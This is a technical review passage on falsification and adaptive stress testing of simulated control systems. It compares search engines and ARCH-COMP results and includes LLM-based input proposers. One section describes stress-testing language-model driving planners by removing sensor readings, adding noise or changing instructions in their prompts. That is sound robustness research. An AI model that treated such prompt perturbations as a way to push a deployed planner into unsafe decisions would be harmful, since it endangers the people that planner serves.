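This uses few simulations when there are few parameters and the score slopes smoothly. But a single simplex follows a single valley, so the engine can settle in a local minimum without a violation. On a flat stretch, every point has the same score, so there is no worst point and the simplex shrinks towards an arbitrary point. The method also slows down as parameters are added. With 40 parameters, it needs 41 simulations before its first move.

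### CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation

In each generation, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a population of inputs from a multivariate normal distribution, ranks them by robustness, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones. It also stretches the distribution along directions in which recent generations improved. On AT1, one such direction could be more throttle with less brake.

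The engine uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every score by a thousand changes nothing. Ranking doesn't fix the scale problem inside a formula, though, because a signal hidden by another signal never affects the score. The usual default population for ten parameters is ten, so 1,500 simulations allow 150 generations. The engine fails when most scores tie, or when the distribution has shrunk around a local minimum that contains no violation. Restarting with a larger population helps in the second case.

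Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each input. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the margin by which each untried input would satisfy the requirement and gives an uncertainty for that prediction. Suppose one candidate has a predicted margin of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has a predicted margin of 20 with a standard deviation of 15. The first would have to fall five standard deviations below its prediction to violate the requirement, which has a chance of about 3 in 10 million. The second would have to fall only 1.3 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 9%, so a rule that maximises the chance of a violation selects the second.

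The predictions assume that similar inputs have similar scores, but a gear change can violate that assumption. When inputs have many dimensions, nearly every untried input is far from all the earlier ones, so the uncertainty is large everywhere and the choice of the next input becomes almost random. Fitting the standard model also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so the method makes sense only if simulations are slow.

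Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, enters the yearly ARCH-COMP competition with a Bayesian method called ConBO-LS. The method tries to break all the requirements on a model together, so the transmission's ten requirements share one budget of 1,500 simulations. Khandait and colleagues also report that it samples 100 points before it starts using a statistical model to choose them one at a time. It breaks AT2, a limit on engine speed, after 9.7 simulations on average, compared with 7.6 for random sampling, which is before it starts using the statistical model.

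### Learning a cheaper model

ARIsTEO is a tool for models that take hours to simulate. It runs the real model once and fits a surrogate model, a fast approximation in which each output depends linearly on the last two outputs and the last two inputs. S-TaLiRo then searches the surrogate, and ARIsTEO runs the best candidate on the real model. If that run satisfies the requirement, ARIsTEO includes it in the next fit and repeats the search.

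Using a surrogate only works if it can represent whatever causes the failure. A linear model cannot represent gear changes, which may be one reason ARIsTEO never falsified AT1 in the 2026 competition.

FReaK uses a richer surrogate. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as based on Koopman linearisation, which adds variables computed from the original ones so that a nonlinear system looks nearly linear. Air resistance, for example, grows with the square of speed, so a model that includes *v*² as an extra variable can treat it as a linear term, although the equation for *v*² will be only approximately right. FReaK adds up to 20 such variables. It computes the set of states the surrogate can reach, encodes the requirement as constraints, and uses a mixed-integer solver to find the trajectory with the lowest robustness in that set. It then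 runs the corresponding input on the real system and, if there is no violation, refits the surrogate.

The solver finds the worst case of the surrogate directly, so FReaK wastes few simulations. It falsified AT1 in all ten of its 2025 runs, after 4.8 simulations on average. It was also the only tool that year to falsify SC, a requirement on the pressure in a steam condenser with a neural-network controller. By the ranking Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, it was the best tool of 2025 on 20 of 21 requirements when teams could choose the shape of the input signals.

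The advantage was smaller with the fixed signal format. On CC4, a requirement on the chasing cars, the average rose from 177 simulations to 1,350. Simulation counts also exclude solver time. FReaK did not take part in 2026.

FlexiFal fits a decision tree that predicts robustness from the inputs, then samples inputs from the branches where the prediction is negative or nearly negative. Its team chose the size of the initial dataset by trial and error, so an engineer working on an unfamiliar system will probably need more simulations than the competition figures suggest.

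### Learning a finite-state machine

FalCAuN also learns an approximation, but a discrete one. For the transmission, it allows only three throttle values (0, 50 and 100) and two brake values (0 and 325), at control points two seconds apart. It sorts the outputs into bands using the limits in the requirement. It then uses simulations to learn a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that produces an output for every input. A model checker, which can examine all the behaviour of such a machine, looks for an input sequence that breaks the requirement, and FalCAuN tries that sequence on the simulator.

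FalCAuN can reuse one machine for several requirements, which saves simulations. Restricting inputs to a few values can also help. FalCAuN violated AT1 in all ten runs, after 448 simulations, with full throttle and no brake, which is among the combinations it considers. But it would miss a failure that needs 73% throttle. The control points must also be at least as close together as the shortest time limit in the formula, so FalCAuN can't handle the competition's fuel-control requirement with a 0.05-second window.

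### Using the formula and the order of events

ForeSee avoids the scale problem by scoring only one part of the formula numerically. It chooses that part with Monte Carlo tree search, a method many game-playing programs use to choose moves. The formula's parts form a tree, and the search goes down one branch at a time, favouring branches that have scored well but sometimes trying neglected ones. At the bottom it runs CMA-ES for a limited number of generations and uses the result to update the branches' scores. AT1 has only one comparison, so ForeSee has no choice to make, and its results there (8 successes in 10 runs) mostly reflect CMA-ES.

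All the engines so far choose a complete input before the simulation starts. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues, 2018) instead builds the input piece by piece, using a tree of input segments, because a run that ends in a violation often has a recognisable beginning. Early on, the search favours long segments with every input at the minimum or maximum of its range, which gives just four combinations for two pedals. It then adds the midpoint, the quarter points and so on, together with shorter segments. The program stops a run early if its start already breaks the requirement or guarantees that the requirement will hold.

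CRLFal, new to the competition in 2026, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. One neural network chooses the next piece of input based on the system's current output, and another estimates how much reward will follow. CRLFal computes a reward at every step, using a monitor that estimates how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. Robustness would be a poor reward because it is a single number for the whole run. The method needs a simulator that can pause and report its output partway through a run. It also needs inputs to choose during the run, which the F-16 benchmark lacks because only the starting orientation varies.

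### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP 2026. Each team ran its tool ten times on each requirement it entered, with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and submitted the inputs it found so that an organiser could check them. Khandait and colleagues report the number of successful runs and the average number of simulations in those runs. They don't compare running times because the teams used different computers.

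The table gives results for six requirements in the fixed signal format. Each cell shows successes out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets. AT53 and AT54 require the transmission to stay in third or fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. AT6b is similar to AT6a, discussed earlier, but its speed limit is 50 over 8 seconds. CC2 and CC5 concern gaps between the chasing cars.

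| | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (472.6) | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (30.7) | 10 (1.0) |
| AT53 | 10 (1.5) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (13.1) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (13.0) | 10 (1.7) |
| AT54 | 10 (47.9) | 10 (31.4) | 10 (119.0) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (161.0) |
| AT6b | 10 (472.2) | 4 (981.8) | 9 (293.6) | 10 (252.4) | 6 (782.2) | 10 (53.3) | 9 (316.7) |
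| CC2 | 10 (12.4) | 10 (10.8) | 10 (83.5) | 0 | 10 (14.8) | 10 (4.2) | 10 (1.1) |
| CC5 | 10 (37.4) | 10 (33.4) | 10 (91.9) | 10 (52.2) | 10 (32.2) | 10 (4.5) | 7 (250.9) |

Khandait and colleagues name no winner, because no tool was better than all the others throughout. CRLFal came closest on the 16 requirements it attempted, succeeding in all ten runs on 15 of them and in eight runs on the other, CC4, although its team allowed it only 100 simulations per run. But those requirements cover just two models, the transmission and the chasing cars.

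The averages flatter tools that often fail, because they leave out the failed runs. A fairer figure is the expected cost of restarting until the tool succeeds. If a run succeeds with probability *p* after *S* simulations on average, and a failed run uses all 1,500, that cost is

*S* + 1,500 × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

For ForeSee on AT1, this gives 472.6 + 1,500 × 0.2/0.8 ≈ 848 simulations. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of *p*, and differences in set-up can change the results more than sampling error does. On AT6c with the freely chosen signal format, ARIsTEO succeeded in all ten runs in 2025 and in none in 2026, although the two competition reports describe the same configuration.

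### What random sampling can and can't do

Random sampling does surprisingly well. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use 21 requirements from the competition's free format, and the organisers had run random sampling on 17 of them. It found a violation in all ten runs for 12 of those 17, and for ten of those 12 it needed fewer than 80 simulations on average. On CC5 it beat the best specialised tool of 2025, ARIsTEO, with 28.5 simulations against 31.4. Many of these benchmarks are therefore too easy to show that an engine is good.

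AT1 is different because its violations lie in a small corner of the search space, close to full throttle and no braking. In the ten-number version of the problem, at least six of the numbers affect the first 20 seconds. If each of the six had to lie in the best tenth of its range, one random sample in a million would qualify, and a search of 1,500 samples would find a violation about once in 700 runs.

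Knowing which direction to search may not be enough either. ATheNA's handwritten score for AT1 rewards high throttle and low braking, but ATheNA still failed in all ten runs. It uses simulated annealing, whose random steps rarely reach inputs that require several numbers to be at their limits at once.

### Language models as search engines

A person who read AT1 would know to press the accelerator to the floor. LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, tries to use such knowledge by having a large language model propose the inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs. Each run is listed with its score, its outputs at the control points, and its "critical time", the moment that determined the robustness. The language model returns one new input, the simulator runs it, and the result is added to the prompt.

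LLM-Falsifier, using the small 2025 OpenAI model gpt-5-mini at its high reasoning setting, ranked first or joint first on 14 of the 21 requirements against the 2025 competition tools. On six of them, including AT1, it found a violation with its first simulation in every run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call this nearly impossible for purely numerical methods, which have no information before the first run. It is unusual, but FReaK also averaged one simulation on the F-16 requirement.

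LLM-Falsifier failed in every run on four requirements: AT51 and AT54, which concern gear changes; SC; and NNβ, which concerns a neural-network controller for a levitating magnet. To save money, it was limited to 100 simulations per run instead of 1,500, so a higher limit might have produced some successes. But the lower limit can't be the whole explanation, because FReaK broke all four requirements in every run, with averages between 2.4 and 45.1 simulations. On NN, a stricter version of NNβ, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one of ten runs. Random sampling needed 38.6 simulations on average for NN, so with a limit of 100 it would be expected to succeed in more than nine of ten runs.

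To find out which information helped, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to measure their effect. They used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, and added the information in stages:

| | Scores only | + names and formula | + outputs | + critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| AT6a | 7 (42.6) | 9 (33.9) | 10 (15.3) | 10 (9.7) |
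| CC3 | 10 (14.7) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| CC5 | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| NNx | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |

Giving the model the names and the formula accounted for most of the improvement on AT1 and CC3. On AT6a, showing it the outputs also helped. The extra information made the search worse on CC5, a nested requirement on two pairs of cars, possibly because the formula suggested a wrong strategy, while the model experimented more freely when it had only the scores.

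Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when names carry little meaning or when the score changes in steps, as it does with gears. It is also slow, averaging 81.8 seconds per iteration with gpt-5-mini on the transmission. Finding a violation of AT6b took 4.7 iterations, or about six and a half minutes, while random sampling needed 251 simulations. Random sampling would therefore finish first whenever a simulation takes less than about 1.5 seconds.

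GLLMPro, which entered the 2026 competition, works similarly but uses the larger GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. It requests up to eight candidates at a time and discards duplicates and invalid ones before simulating. Its results are also uneven. It broke AT1 on the first attempt in all ten runs, but on AT54 it needed more than three times as many simulations as random sampling. With the full budget of 1,500 simulations and the fixed signal format, it did break NNβ in all ten runs, after 170 simulations on average.

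### Could the models have seen the answers?

The benchmarks and formulas are public, and the competition's shared repository holds its validation results. The 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues also prints ATheNA's hints in plain English, including the advice to maximise the throttle and minimise the brake for AT1. A language model trained on such material might recall a solution instead of working it out. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not test for this, and the gain from adding names and formulas fits both explanations, since a model could use a name either to recall a solution or to infer one.

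Some evidence counts against simple recall. The same list of hints gives specific throttle values for AT51, yet LLM-Falsifier never falsified AT51. AT1 can also be falsified without recall, using ordinary knowledge about cars. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b briefly explained that high throttle and low brake would exceed the speed limit.

A third possibility, which may matter more, is that the language model simply tends to try extreme values. This would work well on all six requirements that LLM-Falsifier broke at the first attempt, because ATheNA's hint for each is to push inputs towards the ends of their ranges. The ablation gives this idea some support. With no names and no formula, gpt-5-nano broke AT2 after 1.5 simulations on average and CC2 after 2.6, compared with 7.6 and 15.4 for random sampling. On NNx it needed only one.

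A program that holds the inputs constant and tries the extremes first, like the tree search by Ernst and colleagues, would find a violation of AT1 within four simulations without any language model, so it would be a more informative baseline than random sampling. Other useful tests would give the signals misleading names or move the violation away from the extremes. If performance collapsed when only the names changed, the gain would have come from the names' meanings. Separating reasoning from memory would take a new system that has meaningful names but that no model has seen.

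### Choosing an engine

A sensible first step is to run about a hundred random samples and, where there are few inputs, every combination with each input held constant at an extreme value. This would falsify many of the competition's requirements. If it finds no violation, the scores are still useful as starting data for a more sophisticated engine.

The choice of method also depends on how long a simulation takes. In a ten-hour night, one computer can make 36,000 runs of a second each, 600 runs of a minute, or ten runs of an hour. With runs of a second, S-TaLiRo's walk and CMA-ES are good choices because they take almost no time to choose the next run. CMA-ES can also simulate a whole generation in parallel. With runs of a minute, the extra computation of Bayesian optimisation, a FReaK-style surrogate or a language model is worthwhile. Industrial models are often in this range. For example,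 Deshmukh and colleagues tested a powertrain prototype that needed almost five seconds to simulate one second of driving. With runs of an hour, a surrogate is almost unavoidable, and the engineer should check how well it predicts a few actual simulations before trusting its suggestions.

Nelder–Mead and Bayesian optimisation are best for problems with up to about ten numbers, and CMA-ES can handle several dozen. For longer inputs, it helps to build the signal over time, or to start with few control points and add more. A search with too few control points can miss a violation. In another experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues, the system failed only if a signal fell at a certain rate within a two-second window. S-TaLiRo found no violation in 2,000 simulations with two control points or with four, but found one in 17 simulations with eight. Deshmukh and colleagues' own tool started with two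 points, added more automatically, and found the violation in 206 simulations.

Any access to the system beyond its inputs and outputs widens the choice of search methods. If the simulator can pause, tree search and reinforcement learning become possible. If the signals have meaningful names, a language model is worth trying, at least for the first few proposals. If the engineer can see the system's operating modes, the score can measure how many mode changes separate a run from a violation, which guides the search where ordinary robustness is flat. Abbas and colleagues built this into S-TaLiRo. On one transmission requirement involving modes, the walk with this score found a violation in 94 of 100 repetitions, compared with 55 for random sampling.

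When an engine has used its budget without finding a violation, it is usually better to run the next thousand simulations with an engine that makes a different assumption than with the same one. ForeSee used its full budget ten times on CC2, where random sampling needs about a dozen runs to find a violation.

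## Searching for the most likely failure: adaptive stress testing

Unlike the falsification engines described so far, adaptive stress testing (AST) must account for how likely the disturbances are. The search maximises a single number, so that number must combine failure with likelihood, and how it combines them affects which run the search returns.

### Four small errors or one large one

Suppose a sensor makes one error at each of four time steps. The errors are independent, each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the system fails if they add up to 6 or more. The density of a sequence of errors is

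*p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>4</sub>) = (2π)<sup>−2</sup> exp(−(*x*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>² + *x*<sub>3</sub>² + *x*<sub>4</sub>²)/2),

so the likeliest failing sequence is the one with the smallest sum of squares. That is four errors of 1.5, with a sum of squares of 9. A single error of 6 and three of zero also cause a failure, but their sum of squares is 36. The log-densities differ by (36 − 9)/2 = 13.5, which means that the four small errors have e<sup>13.5</sup>, or about 730,000, times the density of the single large one.

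### The search as a Markov decision process

Lee and colleagues express the search as a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of repeated choice: an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. In most uses of reinforcement learning, the agent would be the car or the aircraft. In AST the agent controls the environment, and the system under test is part of the world that responds to it:

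- The state is the state of the whole simulator, which includes both the system under test and its environment.
- The action is the disturbance *x*<sub>*t*</sub> for the next time step, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's acceleration.
- The transition is one step of the simulator.
- The reward is log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) at each step, where *p* is the disturbance model and *s*<sub>*t*</sub> the current state. At the end of the run, the agent also receives a bonus *R*<sub>E</sub> if the system failed, or loses the miss distance *d* if it didn't.

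The miss distance measures how close the run came to a failure. For two aircraft, Lee and colleagues use their distance at the closest point of the encounter. The agent tries to maximise the return *G*, which is the sum of all the rewards in a run:

*G* = Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) + (*R*<sub>E</sub> if the run fails, −*d* if it doesn't).

The bonus is the same for every failure, regardless of how severe the collision is. Once the search has found a failure, it can increase the return only by finding a more likely one.

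### Testing the derivation

Lee and colleagues present a derivation meant to show that maximising *G* also finds the most likely failure. Its last line replaces the sum of log-likelihoods with the product of the likelihoods, leaves *R*<sub>E</sub> and *d* unchanged, and cites the convexity of the logarithm. This equality doesn't hold. The logarithm is concave, and a sum of logarithms equals the logarithm of the product, not the product itself. For four errors of 1.5, the sum is −8.18 and the product is 0.00028.

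The sum and the product do rank failing runs in the same order, because the logarithm is increasing and every failing run earns the same bonus. But they can rank a failing run and a safe one differently. The table shows this for the four-error example, with *R*<sub>E</sub> = 0, which the definition allows, and a miss distance of 6 minus the sum of the errors. It leaves out the constant −3.68 that all four log-densities share.

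| Errors | Log-likelihood | Miss distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | −4.5 | fails | −4.5 |
| 6, 0, 0, 0 | −18 | fails | −18 |

The safe run with four errors of 1 has the highest return. If the product replaced the sum, this run would score about −2 and the most likely failure slightly above 0, so the failure would have the highest return. The last two lines of the derivation therefore have different solutions.

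A bonus above 0.5 solves the problem in this example. In general, *R*<sub>E</sub> plus the log-likelihood of the best failing run must exceed the return of every safe run. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between *R*<sub>E</sub> and −*d* has to be "sufficiently large", but an engineer can't calculate how large without knowing the likelihood of the failure that the search is supposed to find. The units of the miss distance matter too. If *d* is in centimetres instead of metres, the safe run with four errors of 1 scores −202, which is too low to beat the best failing run.

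The usual solution is a very large penalty for runs without a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses 100,000. That makes failure the clear priority, but the difference of 13.5 between a likely and an unlikely failure is tiny compared with the penalty. In the truck study by Warner and colleagues, raising the penalty from 500 to 10,000 raised the share of failing runs from 45% to 96%, while the average log-probability fell from −2,465 to −5,360. These numbers are a rough guide, because intermediate penalties didn't follow a smooth trend and each setting had only 300 training runs. Trying several penalties and comparing the most likely failure from each is still sensible.

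The likelihood term can also go wrong. Koren and Kochenderfer describe it correctly in words, but their printed formula has the sign reversed and would reward unlikely disturbances. In their experiments they replace the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single normal error is its size in standard deviations. Adding these distances over time gives the same total for four errors of 1.5 as for one error of 6. The two failures then get the same reward, although their densities differ by a factor of 730,000. Squaring each distance before adding restores the correct order, because the log-density of a normal distribution falls with the square of the distance.

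### Density and probability

The most likely failure in the four-error example has a density of 0.00028, which is different from the probability of failure. The sum of the four errors has a standard deviation of 2, so a total of 6 is three standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of reaching it is 0.00135. Measuring the errors in units a hundred times smaller would divide the density by 100 million but leave the probability unchanged.

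The difference can be extreme when a run is long. Suppose there are 100 errors instead of four, and the system fails if they add up to 30. This is again three standard deviations, so the probability of failure is still 0.00135. The most likely failure has 100 errors of 0.3, with a sum of squares of 9. An ordinary run, with errors drawn at random, has a sum of squares of about 100. The failure therefore has e<sup>45.5</sup> times the density of an ordinary safe run, even though only about one run in 740 fails. Ordinary runs still account for most of the probability because there are so many more of them. Log-likelihood is useful for ranking failures, but a high value doesn't mean that failures are common.

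### Comparing runs of different lengths

Even the ranking is doubtful when failures happen at different times, because each extra step multiplies the density by another factor. With a standard normal error, a step with no disturbance adds −0.92 to the log-density. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same step adds +1.38, so a longer run looks more likely just because it is longer.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) provides a realistic example. Its model of a pedestrian at a crosswalk has six disturbances per time step, one with a spread of 0.01 and five with a spread of 0.1. If these are standard deviations, a step with no disturbance adds 10.6 to the log-density, which multiplies the density by about 40,000. A search that used this log-density as its reward would earn more reward by delaying the collision.

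Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> for a near mid-air collision after 36 seconds and 6.5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> for another after 48 seconds. The second density is about 12 times the first, but this doesn't show that the longer encounter is more likely, because the simulator advances one second at a time and the longer encounter has 12 more steps. The densities also don't include the chance of the aircraft starting where they did, since each search begins from a fixed initial state.

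One remedy is to subtract the log-density of an undisturbed run of the same length. For normal errors, this leaves minus half the sum of squared distances, so steps without a disturbance add nothing and the units cancel. The result measures how unusual the disturbances are, although it isn't a probability. Another remedy is to give every run the same length by continuing to draw disturbances after the failure. The problem doesn't arise when disturbances come from a finite list, such as "brake" or "hold speed". The product is then the probability that the run begins with that sequence, so runs of different lengths are comparable.

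### Tree search over random seeds

The internal state of the prototype collision avoidance system that Lee and colleagues tested was hidden, so an agent couldn't observe it. Instead, their search controls only the seed, the number that initialises a program's pseudorandom number generator. At each step, the simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model, then returns the disturbance's likelihood, the miss distance, and whether a failure occurred. The same seed always produces the same draw, so replaying a list of seeds from the start returns the simulator to the same state. The engineer only has to ensure that all the simulator's randomness comes from this generator.

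The algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, in which each node of the tree is a list of seeds. Each iteration simulates one complete run:

1. Start at the root and follow branches already in the tree. At each node, either add a new random seed or take the existing seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*). Here *Q* is the average return of earlier runs through that seed, *N* is the number of visits to the node, *n* is the number of times the search has chosen the seed there, and *c* is a constant.
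2. On reaching a list of seeds that isn't in the tree, add it as a new node.
3. Complete the run with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path with the return of the run.

The square root gives a larger bonus to seeds that the search has tried less often. Suppose a node has had 100 visits and *c* is 100, the value Lee and colleagues use. A seed with 40 tries and an average return of −60 scores −60 + 34 = −26. One with 2 tries and an average of −90 scores −90 + 152 = 62, so the search chooses it despite its lower average. The search also limits the number of different seeds at a node to 0.5 × *N*<sup>0.85</sup>, or about 25 after 100 visits. Without such a limit, it could try a new seed at every visit and never identify the promising branches. The program also keeps the best complete run found so far, since an average can hide a single excellent run.

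Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so this search can't make a gust slightly stronger. It can only keep useful draws and build on them. In the four-error example, about one draw in 15 is at least 1.5, so about 60 draws would supply four of them if the search could recognise each useful draw immediately. In practice it needs many more runs to find out which draws are useful. A single error of 6 would take about a billion draws. Seed-based search therefore favours likely failures even before the reward is taken into account, but it will practically never find a failure that requires one extreme disturbance.

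With equal computing time on the aircraft problem, tree search found more near mid-air collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues replaced the tree with a neural network. In their test, a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph while one or two pedestrians cross. The network receives the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution. The program draws the next disturbances from this distribution. These are the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrians. After each batch of runs, the program adjusts the network so that disturbances from runs with high returns become more probable.

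Unlike seeds, these disturbances have a meaningful order, so the network can gradually strengthen one that helps. It can also produce disturbances that the disturbance model would almost never draw, although it is penalized for their low likelihood. Koren and colleagues found more likely collisions with this method than with tree search, using fewer simulator calls.

The network needs the simulator's state as input, which a true black box wouldn't expose. Koren and Kochenderfer later used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and needs only the initial conditions and the disturbances chosen so far.

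### Go-Explore, for when there is no miss distance

Some failures have no obvious miss distance. Without a miss distance, the agent learns nothing about failure until it causes one, and until then the likelihood term rewards it for ordinary disturbances. Koren and Kochenderfer point out that the reward at each step may therefore lead the agent away from failures, since a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances.

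Their solution adapts *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), a method for solving video games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to complete several tasks before scoring any points. Go-Explore saves the states it has visited, returns to a promising one, and explores from there, whereas an ordinary learner has to rediscover the whole route each time.

In the AST version, the program groups the points its runs reach into cells, each identified by the step number and a rounded value of the latest disturbance. It starts each run by choosing a cell, favoring cells with high estimated returns or few visits. It then replays the disturbances that led there and continues with random ones. When a run reaches a known cell with a better score or by a shorter route, the new route replaces the old one. This method needs no access to the simulator's state, but two very different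 situations can share a cell if their latest disturbances were similar.

Koren and Kochenderfer compared three methods in three crosswalk scenarios, giving each method 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. Every run covered five seconds. In the easy scenario, typical disturbances were enough to cause a collision. In the other two, the pedestrian started two metres further away and a collision required unlikely disturbances.

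| Case | Miss distance in the reward | Steps | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | 50 | found the likeliest collision | found a collision | found a collision |
| Medium | no | 50 | found none | found a likelier collision than Go-Explore | found a collision |
| Hard | no | 100 | found none | found none | found a collision |

The hard case differs from the medium one only in its time step, which is half as long. This doubles the number of decisions, which was enough to make tree search fail.

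Go-Explore finds failures but doesn't make them especially likely, so Koren and Kochenderfer add a second phase, the backward algorithm. It takes a failing run and trains a neural network starting from the last step, then from the second-to-last, and so on back to the beginning. Because the network always starts close to a known failure, training can focus on finding a more likely version. The backward algorithm improved the result in every case where a method had found a collision. The second phase also used batches ten times as large, so part of the improvement may come from the additional simulation.

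### Testing language-model planners

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies AST to language models that act as drivers. The model receives a description of the traffic and chooses one of five actions, such as accelerating or merging left. The search freezes one moment of the drive and changes the prompt. It can remove a sensor reading, add noise, reorder the details, remove the worked examples, or switch between instructions to drive cautiously and aggressively. For each version of the prompt, it collects five decisions from the model and scores either how much the decisions differ or how bad their outcomes would be.

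The reward is the increase in that score from one prompt to the next. Because these increases add up to the score of the final prompt and the reward has no likelihood term, the search looks for the worst prompt. This makes it closer to falsification than to the original AST. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the reward could include a penalty for removing sensors that rarely fail.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on 20 traffic scenes. In a search that covered nearly all 240 possible prompts and measured disagreement by entropy, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, gave more than two different actions on 61% of the prompts. Qwen 3.0, with 8 billion, did so on 24%. The average across the three models was 46%. Two shorter searches, each limited to about a quarter of the prompts, had shares of 45% and 47%. The researchers conclude that a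 partial search is efficient. But a random quarter of the prompts should also give about 46%, so this comparison doesn't show that the search concentrated on bad prompts. Testing all 240 prompts takes only 1,200 model calls per scene, so an exhaustive test may be the better choice for a space this small.

### Failures that a baseline avoids

Engineers who replace one system with another often want to know where the new one is worse. Lee and colleagues' differential AST searches for the most likely run in which the system under test fails and a baseline doesn't. Engineers could also run AST on the new system alone and replay each failure on the old one, but many of those failures would occur in both systems. Differential AST is also useful for checking whether a software update has introduced a fault.

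The method runs two copies of the simulator, one with each system, and gives both the same seed at every step. While the two systems behave identically, they encounter identical disturbances. Once they diverge, each simulator draws from the disturbance model for its own state, so another pilot, for example, can respond differently in each. The reward has the following parts:

| Outcome | System under test | Baseline |
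|---|---|---|
| fails | +*R*<sub>E</sub> | −*R*<sub>E</sub> |
| doesn't fail | −*d*<sub>1</sub> | +*d*<sub>2</sub> |
| each step before the end | + log-likelihood | + log-likelihood |

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the two miss distances. If both systems fail, the bonuses cancel. The pair of simulators has the same interface as a single one, so the seed-based tree search works unchanged, although each run takes twice as much computation.

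This reward doesn't quite match the stated aim. In ordinary AST, all failures earn the same bonus, but here the return also rises with the distance by which the baseline avoids the failure. Suppose the system under test fails in two encounters that the baseline survives. In one, the baseline's miss distance is 10 and the log-likelihoods sum to −40. In the other, the miss distance is 30 and the log-likelihoods sum to −55. Leaving out the bonus, the returns are −30 and −25, so the less likely encounter scores higher. Giving the baseline a fixed reward for every safe outcome would remove this effect, but the reward would no longer indicate how close the baseline came to a failure.

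Lee and colleagues used the method to find encounters that the new collision avoidance system handled worse than its predecessor, as well as encounters that it handled better.

### Learning the distribution of failures

After fixing the kind of failure that AST settled on, a team has to search again, without knowing how many other kinds remain. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, aim to generate many failures, each about as often as it would occur among real failures. The target is the disturbance model restricted to failing runs:

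*p*\*(**x**) ∝ *p*(**x**) if the run with disturbances **x** fails, and 0 otherwise.

In the four-error example, this distribution includes every sequence that adds up to 6 or more. Its density is highest where all four errors are exactly 1.5, but the errors average 1.64 each and vary widely between samples.

Their method, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. In DiFS, the data are sequences of disturbances, and the model takes a desired robustness as an additional input. Failures are too rare at first to provide training data, so DiFS approaches them in stages:

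1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them and record their robustness.
2. Set a threshold that the least robust 30% or 50% of the runs fall below, and train the diffusion model on the recorded runs.
3. Ask the diffusion model for sequences with a robustness between the threshold and the failure level, and simulate them.
4. Lower the threshold using the new results, add the new runs to the dataset, and retrain on the least robust runs collected so far.
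5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with AST on several simulated systems, giving both methods the same number of simulations. In one system, a lunar lander receives noisy measurements of its position and orientation over 200 steps and fails if it misses the landing pad. In another, an F-16's ground collision avoidance system receives noisy measurements of its orientation and rotation. To measure success, they collected 1,000 true failures of each system by random sampling. For the lander, this took two billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core. Coverage is the share of these true failures that have a generated failure nearby.

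| | Lander, DiFS | Lander, AST | F-16, DiFS | F-16, AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that fail | 67% | 91% | 69% | 41% |
| Coverage of true failures | 88% | 3% | 98% | 0.2% |

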